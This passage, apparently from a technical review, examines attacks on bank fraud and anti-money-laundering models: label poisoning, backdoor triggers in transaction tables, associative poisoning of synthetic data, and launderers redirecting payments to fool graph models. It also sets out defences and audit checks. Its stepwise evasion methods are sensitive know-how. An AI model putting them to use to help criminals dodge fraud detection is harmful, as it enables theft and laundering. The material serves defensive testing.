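A filter could become more useful later in an attack, once the amounts have drifted far from the victim's habits. Against the white-box thief, the distance filter reduced losses for four of the six detectors, but by only 3% to 17%. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) examines poisoning in models that predict a number instead of a category. Its attackers balance damage against the risk of detection, because a defender who notices the attack may discard the whole training set.

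### Training on simulated frauds

Paladini and colleagues' own defence is a form of adversarial training. It relies on the idea that a thief can imitate a customer's usual amounts and times but still has to send the money to a different account, usually from a different device. At each retraining, the bank follows four steps:

1. It trains a provisional model in the usual way.
2. It picks genuine transfers at random and changes the recipient, the connection details and other fields that a thief could not easily match. It leaves the amount and time alone.
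3. It recalculates the features and keeps only the altered transfers that the provisional model misses.
4. It puts these in place of the originals, labels them as fraud and trains the final model.

XGBoost gained the most. Its average loss in the black-box attacks fell from about €187,000 to €1,330, and it lost nothing to the grey-box thief. The white-box thief still avoided detection almost every time but stole 18% to 84% less, because fewer profitable transfers could pass. Active learning gained little, and in one black-box attack its losses rose by 32%.

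The defence increased false positives by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the model. If a bank wrongly flags 5,000 of 100,000 genuine transfers, the defence would raise that to between about 5,670 and 9,140. The researchers had ruled out any setting that more than doubled the false positives, so the upper figure partly reflects the limit they chose.

Some of the benefit may come simply from flagging more transfers. Among the undefended detectors in the table, losses rise consistently as false-positive rates fall. Ventura's results only partly follow this pattern. The SVM, which wrongly flagged 17.7% of genuine transfers, lost the least in the black-box test, but the other seven detectors' losses do not follow the order of their false-positive rates. A tester could measure what the simulated frauds add by lowering the undefended model's threshold until it raises as many false alarms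 as the defended model, then comparing their losses. Paladini and colleagues do not report this comparison.

It matters because real systems flag far fewer payments. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payment company Ant International intervenes in only 0.5% of transactions, because each intervention inconveniences customers. The undefended Milan detectors wrongly flagged about nine to 19 times that share of genuine transfers. A bank that can raise few alerts would have to increase its threshold to offset the extra false alarms, and so lose some of the protection. It would also miss more fraud to begin with, which would put more wrong labels into its training data.

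The defence works mainly by stopping the thief's first attempts and does less once a theft has gone through. In one grey-box attack on the SVM, the defence cut the total stolen from €304,903 to €96,294, but the weekly growth in thefts rose from 83% to 256%. The 256% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only four undetected victims across three runs. The researchers acknowledge the weakness and suggest adding simulated frauds that grow over time.

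### Waiting for customers to complain

In Paladini and colleagues' simulation, victims never complain, even when they lose thousands of euros over two months, so only the detector can stop the thefts. Many real customers would notice, and their complaints would stop the thefts and reveal which labels were wrong. In the toy example, if the customer disputes the three thefts, the bank can remove them from the calculation, and the limit drops back to €200. If the bank refunds the customer but does not correct its records, the limit stays at about €273.

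A bank can allow for late labels in its training schedule. *Temporal Knowledge Distillation for Time-Sensitive Financial Services Applications* (2023) added a month of new data at a time and left a one-month gap for fraud claims to arrive, so the model tested from January had learned only from November's transfers. Under such a schedule, a thief who starts on 1 March cannot influence the model before the start of May, and any theft the victim reports by then enters the training data correctly labelled. The bank can still retrain every week if it leaves out the newest records.

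The customer's history changes as soon as a theft goes through, so this gap does not protect it. The bank could keep unconfirmed transfers out of the history too, but then genuine new recipients would keep looking new, and the model would probably raise more false alarms about them.

Some complaints also take longer than a month to arrive. Han and colleagues' model partly avoids the problem by needing fewer labels. It first learns patterns of behaviour from 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories. For Ant's wallet business, then training it on 76 confirmed frauds gave better results than training a new model on all 732. A bank with such a model could limit itself to labels it had checked carefully. But the unlabelled histories would still contain missed fraud, and Han and colleagues did not test how a criminal could exploit it.

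Banks can estimate how many complaints are still to come. If 60% of complaints usually arrive within a month, and a bank has received 120 about March's payments by then, it can expect about 200 in total. About 80 frauds would still be labelled as legitimate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates fail if the reporting pattern changes, and that the frauds people report early may differ from the rest. A thief who takes small sums that customers overlook would cause both problems and make the bank's estimate too low.

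Checking accepted payments directly is more reliable but expensive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains why it matters which payments the bank checks. If labels are only late, the bank's measurements of its model are out of date. If the chance of getting a label depends on the model's decision or on whether the payment was fraudulent, the measurements are biased, and waiting will not correct them. Checking a random sample avoids this bias.

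Suppose one accepted transfer in 10,000 is a missed fraud. A bank that phones customers about 3,000 random transfers would find 0.3 frauds on average. If half of the missed frauds are among the 2% of transfers that go to new recipients in rising amounts, 3,000 calls about those transfers would find seven or eight on average. The bank could make most of its calls about this suspicious group and keep a smaller random sample to learn about missed fraud outside it.

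The Milan experiments cover only payment fraud. In AML the loop could be slower, but wrong labels would stay in the data longer, because the bank has to wait for evidence such as a police request or a suspicion about a connected account.

Retraining can be risky even when the labels are correct. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) studies systems that retrain on the software samples least like their old data. The attacker cannot get a false label into the training set, so they try to do harm with correctly labelled samples. A bank that chose its most unusual payments for retraining might give criminals a similar opportunity.

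### What synthetic fraud leaves out

Only about one in eight of the frauds in Paladini and colleagues' later data set was real, so the detectors learned mostly from frauds that a program had generated. They were then tested against a thief whose behaviour the same researchers had designed. Real criminals may behave differently from both the generated frauds and the designed thief.

The same difficulty affects the results for the defence. The defence alters the recipient and connection details of genuine transfers, and the simulated thief used random values for these fields. It might do worse against Ventura's thief, who imitates the victim's connection, or when malware redirects a payment that the customer is making on their own device. Paladini and colleagues included redirected payments among their synthetic frauds, but they designed the defence only for thieves who log in from elsewhere.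 They did not test it against a thief who adapts to it, and they leave this for future work.

The thief's surrogate model also had an unusual advantage because it learned from the same bank's data. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the attack with data from another institution.

The amounts stolen are even less certain. The transfers date from 2012 to 2015. The records list no account balances, so apparently nothing stopped the simulated thief from taking more than a victim had. Ventura's highest total is about €1 million per domestic victim, in a data set where the average transfer was about €1,800. Such figures can help compare detectors but do not predict a bank's losses.

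The amount stolen also depends on the attack method. *AdvBench*, another Milan thesis, written by Biarese in 2022–23, added five methods to the simulations. Four of them follow the gradient of the surrogate's error, as attacks on image classifiers do. These four produced frauds that were harder to detect but stole far less money than methods that use only the surrogate's outputs, except when the thief had full knowledge. Biarese attributes this to the lower accuracy of the surrogates they relied on. A bank that tested only with attacks adapted from image classification could therefore underestimate its losses.

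A bank can avoid some of these problems by using frauds that its own customers reported late. It would train two models on an old training set, one with the original labels and one with labels corrected by later complaints. It would then compare their recall on fraud from the following months at the same number of false alarms. The difference measures how much real missed fraud harmed the model. It probably understates the harm a deliberate attacker could do. The bank can run this comparison only if it kept the original labels.

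## Checking labels and hidden triggers when records are restricted

A thief whose frauds go unreported can mislead the next model without access to the bank's systems. Insiders and suppliers can corrupt the model more directly by changing labels or planting hidden triggers.

### How much harm a few wrong labels do

In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on 1,000,000 insurance claims, then trained another after flipping 5% of the labels. Recall on fraud fell from 88% to 47%, and precision fell from 79% to 38%.

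The paper is unclear about which labels were flipped. One passage mentions 5% of the fraud labels, and another mentions 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels. If 3.5% of the claims were fraudulent, flipping only fraud labels would mark 1,750 frauds as genuine. Flipping both kinds would also mark 48,250 genuine claims as fraud, more than the 33,250 frauds that kept their correct label.

The reported results are also inconsistent. A recall of 47%, a false-positive rate of 2.8% and a precision of 38% can all be correct only if about 3.5% of the test claims are fraudulent. Accuracy would then be about 95%, but the paper reports 74.5%, which would require about 45% of the claims to be fraudulent.

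Random flipping should do much less damage to a model with this much data. Suppose a fraction q of the claims with certain features are fraudulent, and somebody flips each label with probability e. The fraction labelled as fraud becomes

e + (1 − 2e) · q.

With e = 0.05, this fraction is above one half exactly when q is, so a model that flags claims more likely than not to be fraudulent would make the same decisions. It would also rank the claims in the same order. If only the fraud labels are flipped, the fraction becomes 0.95q, and the model misses only claims with q between 0.5 and about 0.53. Real forests partly memorise wrong labels, so some loss is plausible, but a fall of 41 points is hard to explain this way.

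Flipped labels in the test data could explain the lower recall, but not the lower precision. Kure and colleagues describe flipping labels before splitting the data into training and test sets. If they also flipped 5% of both classes in the test data, even a perfect detector would catch only 33,250 of the 81,500 cases labelled as fraud, for a measured recall of 41%.

Other experiments with random forests gave different results. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in two sets of small images. The random forest lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, while logistic regression lost up to seven. But in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of flipped labels rose to about 60%. The fall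 from 88% to 47% is therefore a single result that a bank can't reliably use to estimate its own losses.

Random label flips also imitate an attacker poorly, because an attacker would concentrate the flips on one type of fraud. Suppose a training set has 20,000 frauds, of which 1,000 follow one pattern, and the model catches 88% of those 1,000 and 88% of the rest. An attacker who relabels the 1,000 as legitimate changes 5% of the fraud labels. If the next model misses the whole pattern, overall recall falls only to about 84%, but every fraud that follows the pattern gets through.

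Honest labelling mistakes also cluster, so a cluster of wrong labels is a reason to look more closely but isn't proof of an attack. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) treats hidden fraud as a labelling error that depends on both the record and its neighbours, and in which mostly fraud is labelled legitimate rather than the reverse. *AMLgentex* (2025) lets researchers add similar errors to simulated AML data, including false suspicion of accounts that happen to deal with a launderer.

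### Backdoors in tables of transactions

Let f be a model trained on clean data, f* the backdoored model, and T the operation that adds the trigger to a record. The attacker wants

f*(x) = f(x) for almost every clean record x, and

f*(T(x)) = y for almost every record x that carries the trigger,

where y is the label the attacker has chosen. For a thief, y is "genuine", and only the fraudulent records matter. The attack success rate is the share of triggered records that receive the label y.

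In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) tested a backdoor designed for tables that mix numbers with categories. They converted each category into a number based on how common it was, then searched for one small shift across the fields that pushed records towards the chosen label. They applied the shift to a random share of the training records, relabelled them and turned the converted numbers back into categories. The shift is added to each record's own values, so the altered records don't all contain the same odd entry.

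The researchers tested the attack on XGBoost and three neural networks, using five public data sets that covered census incomes, bank marketing, forest types, particle physics and the European card payments from the evasion experiments. With 1% of the training records poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most cases, and accuracy on clean records hardly changed. XGBoost was no safer than the networks, even though the researchers had designed the trigger used against it on a different model.

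The card results are weaker evidence than they look. When the chosen label was "genuine", the success rates at 1% poisoning were between 99.86% and 99.98%. The data contains only 492 frauds, so a single test on frauds alone would give either 100% or at most 99.8%. Unless these figures are averages over several runs, the test must have included many genuine payments, which a model without a backdoor would also classify as genuine. When the chosen label was "fraud", success was also above 99%, which the large share of genuine payments cannot explain. But that trigger makes genuine payments look fraudulent, so it would help an attacker flood investigators with alerts but not steal money.

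The census data is more informative because its two classes are more balanced, at 76% and 24%. The attack on XGBoost succeeded at least 98.5% of the time in both directions on this data.

Few outsiders could poison 1% of a bank's records, because that is almost six times the number of frauds in the card data, and the attacker must also control the poisoned records' labels. A data supplier could do it easily. Tajalli and colleagues also tested an attacker with access to only a tenth of the data. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time on the card data, though its success rate fell as low as 52% on the smallest dataset. They then uploaded poisoned data to Google's Vertex AI, a commercial service that trains models automatically. The service gave no warning, and the backdoors worked at least 97% of the time.

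Some newer pre-trained models can be compromised with far fewer poisoned records. These models read a set of labelled examples each time they make predictions, instead of training on a bank's data. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) put ten poisoned rows among 2,000 examples of computer network traffic. One model then classified malicious traffic containing the trigger as harmless 96% of the time, and another did so 99.7% of the time. The main trigger set some fields to ten standard deviations above their average, which a simple range check would catch. When the attacker could only choose among real, correctly labelled rows, accuracy did not fall systematically. A bank using such a model should guard the example set as carefully as a training set and recheck it after every change.

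### Reviewing decisions a second time

The simplest check on labels is to have someone else decide a sample of cases without seeing the first analyst's conclusion. This reviewer needs the payments, the customer's explanation and any notes made at the time.

A random sample of decisions gives a good estimate of the overall error rate but can easily miss a small attack. The bribed analyst in the threat model wrongly dismissed 20 of a bank's 10,000 alerts in a year. A random review of 500 decisions would include one of those 20 on average, and would miss all of them about 36% of the time. If the reviewer also disagrees with 5% of honest decisions, the one corrupt dismissal would be mixed in with about 25 honest ones. If the bank knew the network's pattern, it could review all 25 alerts that showed it and find all 20 wrongful dismissals. If it doesn't know the pattern, it could start with those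 that involve a lot of money but lead to few reports.

Comparing analysts with one another helps to choose. Raw agreement is misleading when most alerts end in dismissal. If two analysts each dismiss 92% of alerts at random, they agree 85% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two agree on 90% of alerts, κ is only about 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

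The bank can find a corrupt analyst by comparing analysts' decisions on alerts of the same kind. Suppose colleagues dismiss 60% of these alerts, and one analyst dismisses 20 out of 20. An honest analyst with the same 60% dismissal rate would have about a one in 27,000 chance of doing that. In 2,000 such comparisons, the bank would expect fewer than 0.1 results that extreme by chance. The method fails if one analyst handles every alert of that kind, because there is nobody to compare with. Sending a few randomly chosen alerts to two analysts avoids this problem.

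For AML, the comparison of analysts and the second review both have to stay inside the bank, because the decisions reveal which customers it reported. Replacing customers' names with pseudonyms has little effect on the comparison, as long as each analyst keeps a single code. It hinders the second review more, because a reviewer may need the customer's name to check whether a company exists or an invoice is real.

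### Scoring records that look wrong

Reviewers cannot read millions of records, so banks need a program to rank them. An outlier score measures how unusual a record's features are and needs no labels. A label-error score measures how badly the label fits the features. An influence score estimates how much the model's predictions would change if the record were left out of training.

Outlier scores did badly at detecting the records poisoned by CatBack. In the census data, which had 520 poisoned records, the isolation forest method flagged 520 records, all of them clean. Another method found 94 of the 520 poisoned records but also flagged 14,204 clean ones.

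Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared label-error scores and found that none was best in every test. The most reliable method averaged a model's predictions over all of training, then measured how much higher the best alternative label scored than the recorded one. In a set of images with 100 classes and 20% wrong labels, the researchers let it flag as many images as there were errors. It missed about 9% of the errors when they were random, but 18% when each class was confused with one particular other class. An attacker would prefer concentrated errors like these.

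The benchmark includes card fraud, but the researchers cut that data to a ratio of one fraud for every two genuine payments. At realistic fraud rates, false alarms would make up far more of the reviewers' queue.

Wrong labels are also harder to detect after long training, because a neural network eventually memorises them and the usual scores then look almost normal. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a signal that remains. For each record, they compute which parts of the network would change if it were trained on that record, ignoring the size of the change. They compare this pattern with the average pattern for the recorded label, then repeat the calculation as if the record had the closest other label. If the other label fits better, they flag the record.

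On images that people had labelled badly, the method ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one 94–96% of the time. Older scores, including one based on influence, did so 73–76% of the time. The method flagged 31–72% of the wrong labels, and nearly all the labels it flagged were wrong. But it missed many mistakes between similar classes. In one dataset, it found 28% of those, compared with 54% of the cruder mistakes. Wrongly dismissed laundering alerts are probably more like the mistakes between similar classes, because they resemble alerts that were correctly dismissed.

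This audit is appealing because the records can stay with their owner. For a two-class problem, the owner sends the auditor eight numbers per record, and a program trained to reconstruct the records from these numbers could recover only an average image of the class. However, two of the eight numbers are the recorded label and its alternative, so with an AML model, an outside auditor could learn from the recorded label whether the bank had reported the customer. The auditor must also trust the owner to compute the numbers honestly, which is a poor assumption when the suspect is an insider. The method needs a neural network, so it wouldn't work on XGBoost, and Li and colleagues tested it only on images and text.

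They also found that a copy of the model saved early in training is easier to audit because it has not yet memorised the errors. A bank that trains neural networks could easily keep such copies.

### Searching a model for triggers

A trigger search starts from the model. The tester looks for a small change that makes many different records switch to the same label. Tajalli and colleagues tried four defences on their backdoors:

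- Spectral Signatures looks for training records that leave an unusual trace inside the network. It failed in more than three-quarters of cases, even though the researchers told it how many records were poisoned.
- Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger and checks whether one label is suspiciously easy to reach. It detected none of the backdoors.
- Beatrix compares correlations between the network's internal signals. It also detected none.
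- Fine-pruning removes parts of the network and retrains the rest. On the card data it cut the success rate to 0.15% for one network but left it at 91% for another.

Researchers developed these tools for neural networks, and none of the published results cited here covers XGBoost, the kind of model banks mostly use. A tester can still search a tree model such as XGBoost for triggers by trial and error, changing a few fields in known frauds and watching the score. But a backdoor is hard to tell from an ordinary weakness. For example, lowering the amount to £5 makes most frauds look genuine even if nobody has tampered with the model. If the bank suspects a data set it bought, it can train a second model without that data and check whether the same changes still make frauds look genuine.

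Retraining on newer data weakens some backdoors. In a test that simulated a change in the data, retraining cut the backdoor's success rate to 19% and 24% for one type of network but left it above 91% for another.

The search for hidden triggers needs little confidential data. Confirmed frauds or invented laundering cases can replace suspicious activity reports (SARs), so an outside specialist could run the search. Data minimisation is a bigger obstacle. If the trigger is a phrase in the payment reference, a tester cannot find it once the bank has removed that field from their copy of the data.

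### Comparing with a small trusted dataset

A bank can also reserve a small set of records whose labels it has checked especially carefully, and deny suppliers and most staff access to it. Before accepting a purchased batch, the bank trains one model with the batch and one without, then compares their recall on the trusted records at the same number of false alarms.

The collection has to be large enough to reveal the attack. With 100 trusted frauds, a fall in recall from 80% to 60% means 20 more misses, which is hard to overlook. If the attacker has hidden a pattern that accounts for two of the 100, the bank sees at most two more misses and would attribute them to chance. The bank therefore needs several examples of each pattern it cares about. Like any test on ordinary records, the comparison also won't reveal a backdoor.

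For fraud, the bank can build the collection from victims' complaints and from payments it has confirmed by phone. Few laundering cases can be labelled with certainty. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of laundering through insurance claims, found from public court records that none of the reported cases in its data had led to a prosecution for laundering. An AML collection will therefore mostly contain cases on which several careful reviewers agree, although those reviewers can all make the same mistake.

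| Check | Records it needs | With pseudonyms | After deletion | With SARs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second review | Payments, notes, explanations | Harder, since names help to test explanations | Fails without the case file | Outsiders can relabel payments; only staff can compare the results |
| Agreement between analysts | Decisions, alert type, analyst | Works if analysts keep one code | Covers only surviving decisions | In-house only |
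| Outlier scores | Features | Works, but changing codes hide linked accounts | Misses deleted records | Works |
| Label-error and influence scores | Features, labels, model | Works | Needs the exact training set | In-house only |
| Trigger search | Model, some illicit cases | Works unless the field is missing | Works if the model survives | Works with fraud or invented cases |
| Trusted dataset | Verified cases, ability to retrain | Works | Needs the suspect batch and the trusted set | In-house for real AML cases |

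A bank short of time could start by comparing analysts for AML and using the trusted dataset for fraud. Each check is designed to find a specific kind of damage and doesn't depend on the poisoned records being unusual.

### Why removing suspect records can backfire

A bank has reason to be cautious about letting a program delete suspicious records. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* tested attacks on models that predict numbers, such as loan interest rates, and compared several defences with having none. When the attacker put most weight on avoiding detection, the prediction error was usually higher with a defence than without one.

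A common kind of defence discards the records the model predicts worst, assuming they are poisoned. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are poisoned, but the attacker keeps them close to the ordinary pattern. Removing the 100 worst-predicted records then mostly deletes genuine, difficult cases and leaves the poison in place. With enough poison, the model shifts so far that it predicts the genuine records worse than the poisoned ones. Many of these defences also require the user to specify how many records to remove, which a bank would not know.

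The researchers' own defence, which removes records that fall outside the model's range of uncertainty, did better than most when more than 20–30% of the data was poisoned. A method that relied on a trusted dataset also did well, except on house prices.

The experiments did not test classification, so it is uncertain how far this applies to fraud models, which choose between two labels. An attacker on a regression model can change a label slightly, which is impossible when there are only two labels. The largest shares of poisoned data are also far beyond what a bank's customers could supply, though a data vendor could reach them. Some defences did reduce the damage when the attack was crude and the poisoned share was below about 15%.

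The same mechanism should apply to fraud detection, where its effect could be worse because genuine frauds are rare and hard to predict. If a million payments include 1,000 frauds, a filter that removes the worst-predicted 1% takes out 10,000 records, which could include many of the frauds. In the Milan experiments on missed fraud, filters gave no clear benefit, although the results were too noisy to prove harm.

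Evidence from app stores supports the same conclusion. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used three detectors, which agreed on 7,598 suspect labels among 870,514 apps. Removing suspect apps never improved the model, and removing more of them did more harm, partly because the test data contained the same kind of errors. By contrast, Li and colleagues improved accuracy by an average of 11.5 points by removing flagged records, but many of their data sets had far more wrong labels. A bank should therefore send flagged records to a reviewer, correct the labels that prove wrong, and keep the rest.

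### Synthetic data in place of real records

Some banks may hope to avoid the restrictions by sharing synthetic data. A program called a generator learns the statistical patterns in the real records and produces artificial records, which the bank gives to an inspector or a partner.

According to *PEG-Tab* (2026), synthetic records can reveal who was in the original data even when each column looks realistic, and measures of their similarity to real records do not guarantee privacy. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct the original records, found that one of the generators most faithful to the real data also tended to produce the most vulnerable data. In AML, a near-copy of a real account labelled "reported" could reveal that a SAR was filed on that account.

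Synthetic data is also poorly suited to detecting poisoning. An artificial record has no analyst or case file behind it, and no original to correct. If the inspector finds an odd pattern, someone inside the bank still has to find the real records that produced it. A generator that reproduces the real data less faithfully may remove the pattern.

Poison in the original data can also pass into the synthetic copy. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) showed in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* how an attacker can change the relationship between two features without changing the total for each feature. Let P₁₁ be the share of records that have both features, P₀₀ the share that have neither, and P₁₀ and P₀₁ the shares that have only one. The attacker adds ε to P₁₁ and P₀₀ and subtracts ε from the other two, which strengthens the link between the features if ε is positive and weakens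 it if ε is negative.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 payments, of which 1,000 go to one country and 100 are fraudulent. An attacker relabels 30 fraudulent payments to that country as genuine and 30 genuine payments elsewhere as fraudulent.

| | Frauds before | Fraud rate before | Frauds after | Fraud rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 payments to the country | 40 | 4% | 10 | 1% |
| 9,000 other payments | 60 | 0.67% | 90 | 1% |
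| All 10,000 payments | 100 | 1% | 100 | 1% |

The attacker has changed 0.6% of the labels, and the destination country no longer helps predict fraud. Checking only the total number of frauds and the number of payments to each country will not reveal the change. A generator trained on this data would tend to produce payments with the same false pattern, and a partner bank's model trained on those payments would have the same blind spot, even though the bank received no real records.

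So far the evidence comes from images. Mohus and colleagues poisoned image sets of faces and food and trained two image generators on them. In one case, the correlation between an open mouth and lipstick rose from 0.13 to 0.48 in the generated faces, while each feature stayed about as common as before. The attacks were heavy, and one on another pair of features replaced 58% of the training images. The effect became statistically clear once the attacker controlled more than about 10% of the data, and it was usually weaker in the generated images than in the poisoned training set. The researchers did not test payment tables or measure the harm to a model trained on the generated data.

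They consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to know how every pair of features should be related. That is reasonable for images, but a bank's table has fewer features, and 25 features form only 300 pairs, which a computer can check in moments. The bank could compare each pair in the generator's training data with the same pair in its trusted dataset or an older copy, and ask an analyst to explain the largest changes. It should do this before training the generator, while it can still trace a suspicious pattern to particular records. An attacker could respond by altering relationships among three features at a time. There are 2,300 groups of three among 25 features, and many of those combinations would be too rare in a small trusted dataset to compare.

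## Testing models that analyse networks of accounts

Most of the tests so far alter a payment's own amount, time or label. A graph model scores an account partly by the accounts it is connected to, so a launderer can also lower the score by sending the same money along a different route. To test for this, a bank has to change the connections between records, but it usually has data on only part of the network.

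### How information travels between accounts

Each layer of a graph neural network updates an account's numbers. For every incoming payment, the network computes a message from the sender's numbers and the payment's details, such as its amount and time. It then combines the messages, for example by adding them, to update the recipient's numbers. Many models also pass messages backwards, from recipient to sender. After the last layer, a final calculation turns the account's numbers into a score.

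The number of layers limits which patterns a model can recognise. If messages travel both ways, one layer is enough to show that an account pays 20 others, a pattern called a fan-out. To follow a cycle, in which money returns to the account it started from, the model needs about as many layers as the cycle has payments.

Honest customers produce some of the same patterns. An employer paying wages creates a fan-out, and *AMLgentex* includes fan-outs among both its normal and its laundering patterns. Much laundering follows no set pattern. The IBM data described in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) contains eight standard laundering patterns, but in one of its largest versions, only 19,461 of the 100,604 laundering payments belong to them. The rest are disguised as ordinary spending, such as wages and supplies.

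Banks that use only tree models may need these tests too. If a tree model's features include counts of network patterns, a launderer's new route can change those counts, and with them the score it gives the launderer's transactions. Altman and colleagues added counts of cycles and other network patterns to the features of XGBoost, a tree model. On a small version of the data, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 63%, compared with 57% for the best of their three graph networks.

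A simple graph records only that account A paid account B, so ten payments of £900 in one week look the same as a single payment of £9,000. A multigraph records each payment as a separate connection. In the AML data sets used in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the connected pairs of accounts had several payments between them, and these pairs accounted for over 91% of all payments. A launderer can redirect one of ten payments and leave the other nine in place, and a simple graph cannot represent that change.

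The timing of repeated payments can also help detection. In *Amatriciana*, Di Gennaro, Panebianco and colleagues (2025) built a model that groups payments by hour and processes them in order. It produced 55% fewer false alarms than earlier models, though part of the reduction may come from a new training formula.

### Redirecting one payment

Suppose a laundering network controls accounts A, B, C and D. A pays B, B pays C, and C pays A, completing a cycle. D also pays B. A simple model can check whether A belongs to a cycle by marking A with 1 and every other account with 0, then moving the marks along the payments, one step per layer. Real models learn what to pass on, but some do mark the account being checked.

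The network then sends C's payment to D instead of A.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After two layers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After three layers, original payments | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After three layers, C pays D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mark no longer returns to A, so the model loses its evidence against that account. The number of payments, their amounts and their times are unchanged. B, C and D now form a three-payment cycle, so the total number of such cycles also stays the same, and a bank that monitored only that total would not detect the change.

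The change leaves the launderers' money in D, so they have to spend it from there or find another way to get it to A.

### An attacker who knows the whole model

Heijmans and colleagues automated the search for such changes. Their attacker knows the model, every payment in the graph and the correct labels. The attacker can change the recipients of a limited number of payments but not their senders, amounts or times.

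Trying every option is impossible. The small IBM data set has about 5 million payments and 515,000 accounts, which gives some 2.6 trillion possible single redirections. The researchers therefore let the program treat a payment as if it were split between recipients. If p is the probability of redirecting the payment and q_i the probability that account i is the new recipient, then

share going to the original recipient = 1 − p,

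share going to account i = p · q_i.

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5 for account D, 70% of the payment stays where it was and 15% goes to D. The program calculates how a small change in each share would affect the model's errors, then adjusts the shares to increase the errors. It keeps the sum of all p values within the attacker's budget. To save memory, it works on a limited block of payments and recipients, and regularly replaces the least promising payments. At the end, it draws complete sets of redirections using the p and q values as probabilities, and keeps the set that lowers PR-AUC most.

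In the tests on artificial patterns, the attacker also tries not to disturb the number of short cycles. The program minimises

model's success + λ · (squared change in the number of short cycles),

where short cycles have two or three payments and λ sets how much the attacker cares about them. Raising λ from 0 to 0.05 greatly reduced the change in cycle counts, and the model's PR-AUC under attack rose only from 79.5% to 80.4%. Avoiding this kind of monitoring therefore cost the attacker almost nothing.

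Counting short cycles is a weak check for two further reasons. An attacker can break one cycle and create another, as in the example. Laundering cycles can also be much longer; those in the large IBM data set average nearly eight payments. Heijmans and colleagues acknowledge that a bank tracking other statistics might still notice the attack.

Each artificial graph had 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments, and the model had to recognise 11 patterns. When the attacker redirected 10% of the payments, average PR-AUC fell from 99% to 80%. Redirecting the same number at random lowered PR-AUC less for almost every pattern. For cycles of five and six payments, the attack reduced PR-AUC from nearly perfect to below 60%. PR-AUC stayed much higher for scatter-gather patterns, in which money spreads over several accounts and collects again in one, probably because these patterns have several parallel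 routes, whereas a single redirection breaks a cycle.

Part of the fall may come from how the paper scores the model. Its formulas compare the model's answers with the original labels, so if the attack breaks an account's only cycle, a model that correctly finds no cycle is marked wrong. Keeping the original labels suits laundering, where money stays illicit whichever route it takes, but a model cannot learn to detect a cycle that no longer exists.

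Retraining on attacked graphs (adversarial training) kept PR-AUC at about 88% under the same attack and near 99% with no attack. Training against an attacker who redirected 0.5% of payments worked almost as well as training against one who redirected 10%.

### Moving only illicit payments

The tests on the IBM data are more informative, because no launderer controls a tenth of all payments. In these tests, the attacker could redirect only illicit payments, and only to criminal accounts. The attacker's budget was a share of the illicit payments, and one data set had 1,611 of these in its test period. The researchers did not use the cycle penalty in these tests.

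If the attacker redirected at most 5% of these payments, PR-AUC fell by less than 5%. If the attacker redirected 50%, or about 800 payments, PR-AUC fell by up to a fifth. The table also shows results for a second graph model, Multi-PNA, and for an attacker who could redirect anyone's payments to any account.

| Model and attacker | Payments redirected | Fall in PR-AUC, optimised attack | Fall in PR-AUC, random redirection |
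|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, criminals' payments | 50% of illicit | Up to about 20% | Much smaller |
| Multi-PNA, criminals' payments, data with more crime | 50% of illicit | About 3% | 2% |
| Multi-PNA, criminals' payments, data with less crime | 50% of illicit | About 24% | 4% |
| Main model, anyone's payments | 10% of all | 39% to 70% | 19% to 64% |

The last row shows how strongly the results depend on the limits set for the attacker. In the small data set with more crime, 10% of all test payments is roughly 86,000, and many of them belong to honest customers. A bank that let its simulated attacker move these payments would greatly overestimate the danger.

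The small loss at low budgets doesn't show that the model still caught the redirected payments. If an attacker completely hid a typical 5% of the illicit payments, PR-AUC would fall by only about 5%. A tester should therefore also report how many redirected payments dropped below the alert threshold. At the 50% budget, hiding every redirected payment would have cut PR-AUC by about half or more. The observed loss was smaller, so redirection must often have failed to hide a payment.

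The attacker may also have had too many accounts to choose from. Heijmans and colleagues count an account as criminal if it ever sent or received an illicit payment, which gives 6,357 accounts in the data set with 1,611 illicit test payments. Because wages and purchases paid with dirty money count as laundering in the IBM data, these accounts probably include those of employees and suppliers whom no launderer controls. Heijmans and colleagues also treat every criminal in the data as part of one coordinated group, whereas a real network would have fewer payments to move and fewer accounts to send them to.

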